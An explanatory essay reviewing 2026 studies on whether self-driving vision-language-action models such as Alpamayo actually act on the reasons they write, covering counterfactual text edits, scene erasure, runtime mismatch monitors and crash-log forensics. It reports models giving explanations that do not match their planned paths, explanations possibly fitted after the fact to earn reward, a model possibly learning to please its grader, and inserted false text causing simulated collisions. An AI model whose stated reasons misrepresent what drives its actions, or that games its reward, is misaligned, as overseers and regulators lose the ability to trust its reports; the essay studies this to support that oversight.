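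Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasons explain its driving. A reason can be sensible, and even true of the scene, without being faithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, warns that a model's text can look like reasoning when a separate part of the model chose the action.

Alpamayo's design allows its stated reasons to shape its driving but doesn't require it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains that a vision-language model writes the sentence, and a second network then draws the path using numbers the model stored as it wrote. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber AV Labs, adds that the second network also receives the image features directly, so it could plan without relying on the text.

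NVIDIA tried to connect its model's stated reasons to its driving through training. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the developers linked each explanation in the training data to a specific driving decision and included only the factors that motivated it. The later version, Alpamayo-1.5, had further reinforcement learning that rewarded explanations that agreed with the planned path. But a model can also earn that reward by writing an explanation to fit a path it would have planned anyway.

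Researchers test faithfulness in two ways. They change the stated reason but keep the scene fixed and check whether the path changes, or they change the scene and check whether the reason and path change together. Both tests are approximations because, as *SIFT* (2026) points out, nobody can observe faithfulness directly.

### Changing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the first test on four open models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reason and plan a path, then edited the reason and had the model plan again from the same images and random seed. Some edits changed the stated decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. Others deleted the reason or inserted a decision from a different scene.

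Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = *d*(edited reason) − *d*(paraphrased reason)

Here *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one. The table gives each effect as a percentage of how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked, as a way to judge whether the effect was large.

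| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what it meant. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, and the largest such effect was 19.46% of the blanking effect. Deleting its stated reason moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. The likely explanation is that a correct reason mostly repeats what the model can already work out from the images, while a false one changes the path.

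Manalu and colleagues regard 19.46% as weak coupling, but that figure is relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a severe change. Blanking them moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average, so the strongest edit moved it by 0.64 metres, and by 2.1 metres at the endpoint. That would be a large response to an edit from "nudge left" to "nudge right" but a tiny one to an edit from "stop" to "continue", because a car travelling at 10 m/s that continues instead of stopping ends up more than 40 metres further on after 6.4 seconds. The averages combine both kinds of edit. A better comparison would be with how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new text.

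### Changing the scene

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the object named in each reason, then ran the model again. They did this for 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images.

The planned path did not always change when the stated reasoning did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

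This test can show that an object named in the stated reason didn't affect the driving, but it can't find a cause missing from that reason. One planner in the previous section had apparently learned to treat a queue of cars as a sign of a traffic light. If a similar model's stated reason for stopping were a red light, testers would erase the light but wouldn't think to erase the queue.

The path can also change while the stated reason stays the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, without altering its stated reasons.

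A change in the stated reason is a more useful warning. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added fog, noise and lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenes. When the sentence Alpamayo-R1 gave as its reason changed, its path moved 5.3 times as far as when the sentence stayed the same. This is a correlation, and the damaged images could have changed both the sentence and the path. The study also counted even a one-word difference as a change. Darkening the images altered 39% of the sentences but added only 5 centimetres to the average path error.

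### When the text and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited output. For every scene in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked whether its planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance.

Road curvature could explain part of this. A car that travels 64 metres along a lane with a bend radius of 500 metres ends up about 4 metres to one side of its original heading, even if it stays in the middle of the lane. A nudge around an obstacle is often much smaller than that. In the trash-bin scene from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), the lane bent right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right. Relative to the lane, however, the car did nudge left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.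 The endpoint method would have counted this as a contradiction.

Curvature probably doesn't explain everything, because bends to the left and right should roughly cancel out over 155 scenes. If the car usually moved 1.5 metres in the stated direction, the typical "left" path should end about 3 metres to the left of the typical "right" one, but the median endpoints were only 1 centimetre apart. The car may still have moved as stated if most nudges were over within 6.4 seconds, because a car that passes a bin and returns to the middle of the lane ends up where it would have been without the nudge. Measuring the same 155 paths against the lane, at every point, would show whether the car moved in the stated direction.

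AutoVLA's 202 scenes came from a different dataset, which also makes the comparison with Alpamayo less direct. On the recordings used for Alpamayo, AutoVLA matched in 66 of 74 scenes, still far better than Alpamayo. But in the original 202 scenes, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where a bend in the road is less likely to obscure the direction. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which could determine both its text and its path.

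AutoVLA's high agreement therefore isn't evidence that the text guides the car, and the editing test suggests that the text has little effect. Nguyen and colleagues found a more striking example in ORION. Its developers had written in *ORION* (2025) that its path followed the "reasoning instruction", and the text agreed with the car's speed changes in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene. Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that made ORION plan a shorter path and shuffled its words into nonsense. The nonsense had almost the same effect as the original text, and replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated many times, had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text and path agreed because both depended on the same images.

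### Can the models identify causes?

A faithful reason can still be wrong about the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what matters in a scene, using 7,285 questions about recorded traffic. In a typical scene, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing near a parked car. The green light affects the moving car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The questions ask, for example, whether the moving car would have behaved differently if one of these had been absent.

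The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would score 45.8%. It was NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model rather than a driving model. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%. The researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets causes backwards.

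Models with higher quiz scores did not plan noticeably more accurate paths. The correlation between quiz scores and path errors was −0.1, and UniDrive-VLA, which planned the most accurate paths, came seventh in the quiz. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

The quiz tests what a model can answer when asked, which may differ from what it uses while driving. It gives good reason to distrust a model's account of causes, but it can't show whether a particular sentence influenced a particular path.

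### Why one study found no influence

Chembu and colleagues also tested directly whether the stated reason influences the planned path, and got a different result from Manalu and colleagues. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reason with five others, including one stating that the light had turned red and the car had to brake immediately. The planned path did not measurably change.

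The three studies that edited Alpamayo-1.5's reasons differ greatly in scale and setting.

| Study | Scenes | Inserted text | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded driving events | Edited versions of the model's own reason | Average shift of 0.48 to 0.64 metres when the decision changed |
| Chembu and colleagues | One recorded scene | Five invented reasons | None measurable |
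| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated roads | Reports of a pedestrian or car on an empty road | 15 to 20 metres less travelled after 5.9 seconds |

One explanation, suggested by Nguyen and colleagues' results, is that text matters less when the images are unambiguous. They placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for another car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. The images of an open junction with a green light may have been as unambiguous as those of the blocked lane.

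That explanation doesn't cover the runs in which Chembu and colleagues hid the camera images and the car's recent motion. The inserted reasons still had no effect, even though those inputs could no longer outweigh the text. Perhaps the inserted text never reached the network that draws the path. Nguyen and colleagues guarded against this kind of fault by first reinserting the model's own reason, which changed nothing, and then showing that "pedestrian" shortened the path while "accelerate" lengthened it. Chembu and colleagues don't mention a similar check in their description of their one-scene test.

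Their larger experiment also fits poorly with the idea that the model's stated reasons have no influence on its path. They asked Alpamayo-1.5 to plan 1,000 paths under altered premises, such as a light being red instead of green, and the path stayed essentially the same in only 34% of cases. This doesn't directly contradict that idea, because the altered premise was in the prompt rather than in the model's own reason.

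The one-scene test therefore shows, at most, that the reason can be irrelevant in a particular scene. Manalu and colleagues' study is better evidence about ordinary driving because it covers hundreds of real events and includes a paraphrase control. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are probably too high for real roads, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and may interpret simulated ones poorly. Together, the studies make it likely that the meaning of the text influences Alpamayo-1.5's path, though usually less than the images do.

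Driving isn't necessarily safer when the system's stated reasons have more influence on it. In the pedestrian trials, the car crashed because its path depended on false text. A model that ignored the text would have stopped, but its stated reasons would not have explained its driving.

### Training for faithfulness

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo's performance on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that its paths often improved even when its stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

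They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to look for inconsistencies at five points. It checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification fits the description, whether the decision fits the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. They used its results as part of the reward for their own driving model.

On about 20,000 German scenes, training for path accuracy alone produced reasons that passed all five checks 43% of the time. Adding Pinocchio's verdicts raised this to 61%, but the average path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. A simpler reward, for reasons that resembled an expert's, reached 57.5% with a slightly smaller path error, so most of the gain didn't require Pinocchio.

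The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded to it in 7.6% of these scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is too small to establish that faithful reasoning makes a car more robust. Google's Gemini supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also graded the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

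Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could choose its path without using its stated reasons and still produce an explanation consistent with that path. To rule this out, someone would have to run the editing test on the newly trained model.

### Comparing reason and path while driving

A less ambitious use of stated reasons is to check whether the planned path does what each one says. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5. They first judged the reasons on their own and found 50 unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't in the scene. Of the reasons for keeping to the lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding.

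Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Yu and colleagues then used language models as judges to find the mismatches. When the judges had only the path's coordinates, their F1 scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.62. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the scores to 0.65–0.82, largely because the judges stopped mistaking bends in the road for sideways manoeuvres. The best judge caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and gave four false alarms.

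When used as a safety alarm, the same judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A car that braked hard at every alarm would create new dangers, so it is better to use the judge to mark moments for later review. Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second and one of the more accurate judges took 3.75 seconds per check. The only language-based judge fast enough to keep up was also the least accurate of those with lane information.

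The monitor also relied on people to remove the unreliable reasons first. Without that step, a car that sensibly ignored a false statement would set off an alarm, while one that acted on it would not. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) addresses this problem by predicting whether a reason will be correct while the model is still writing it, and steering the text before the model plans a path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* instead adjusts how strongly the text influences the path.

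### What a reason in a crash log can establish

Suppose a car hits someone pushing a bicycle, and the last reason in its log is "Keep speed because the lane is clear." If the log is authentic and the car recorded the sentence at the time, a regulator can conclude that the software produced those words. The log is worth preserving, but it doesn't establish that the software failed to detect the person. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, Alpamayo-1.5 produced text mentioning a pedestrian in its lane only about three-quarters of the time at distances of 10 to 20 metres. The network that draws the path may have received information about the person that didn't appear in the text.

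Even a stated reason such as "Slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't prove that the pedestrian caused any slowing. The car might have been slowing for a junction, as Uber's car was in Tempe. A company therefore shouldn't be able to clear its software by pointing to a sensible reason in the log.

The regulator can learn more by comparing the sentence with the planned path and the map. If the text was "stop" and the plan was to continue, the two outputs disagreed, and the regulator can see that without access to the network. The comparison doesn't show which output was wrong or why they differed.

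To find out whether the reason contributed to the crash, the regulator would need the exact software release and the recorded sensor data. Investigators would first replay the data unaltered to confirm that the software reproduces the original path. Once it did, they would repeat the replay with the reason paraphrased, with the reason corrected to mention the person, and with the person erased from the images.

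| Result of the replay | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The corrected reason makes the car brake, and the paraphrase doesn't | The false reason probably contributed to the crash |
| The corrected reason changes nothing | The wording probably didn't matter in this scene, so the fault lies elsewhere |
| Erasing the person changes neither the reason nor the path | The software probably didn't use the person's presence, whether or not it detected them |
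| Erasing the person changes the path but not the reason | The person influenced the plan even though the text left them out |

Investigators should repeat each replay with several random seeds and wordings, because a single change could be due to chance. They also can't rely on published results for Alpamayo, because those studies tested the open versions. Carmakers derive smaller models from those versions, and NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026.

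Even a faithful reason would leave the car's priorities largely unknown. One car might count hitting a person as 50 times worse than a needless stop and another as 1,000 times worse, yet both could output "Slow down for the pedestrian." That sentence gives the decision and its cause, but not how likely a collision had to be before the car would brake.
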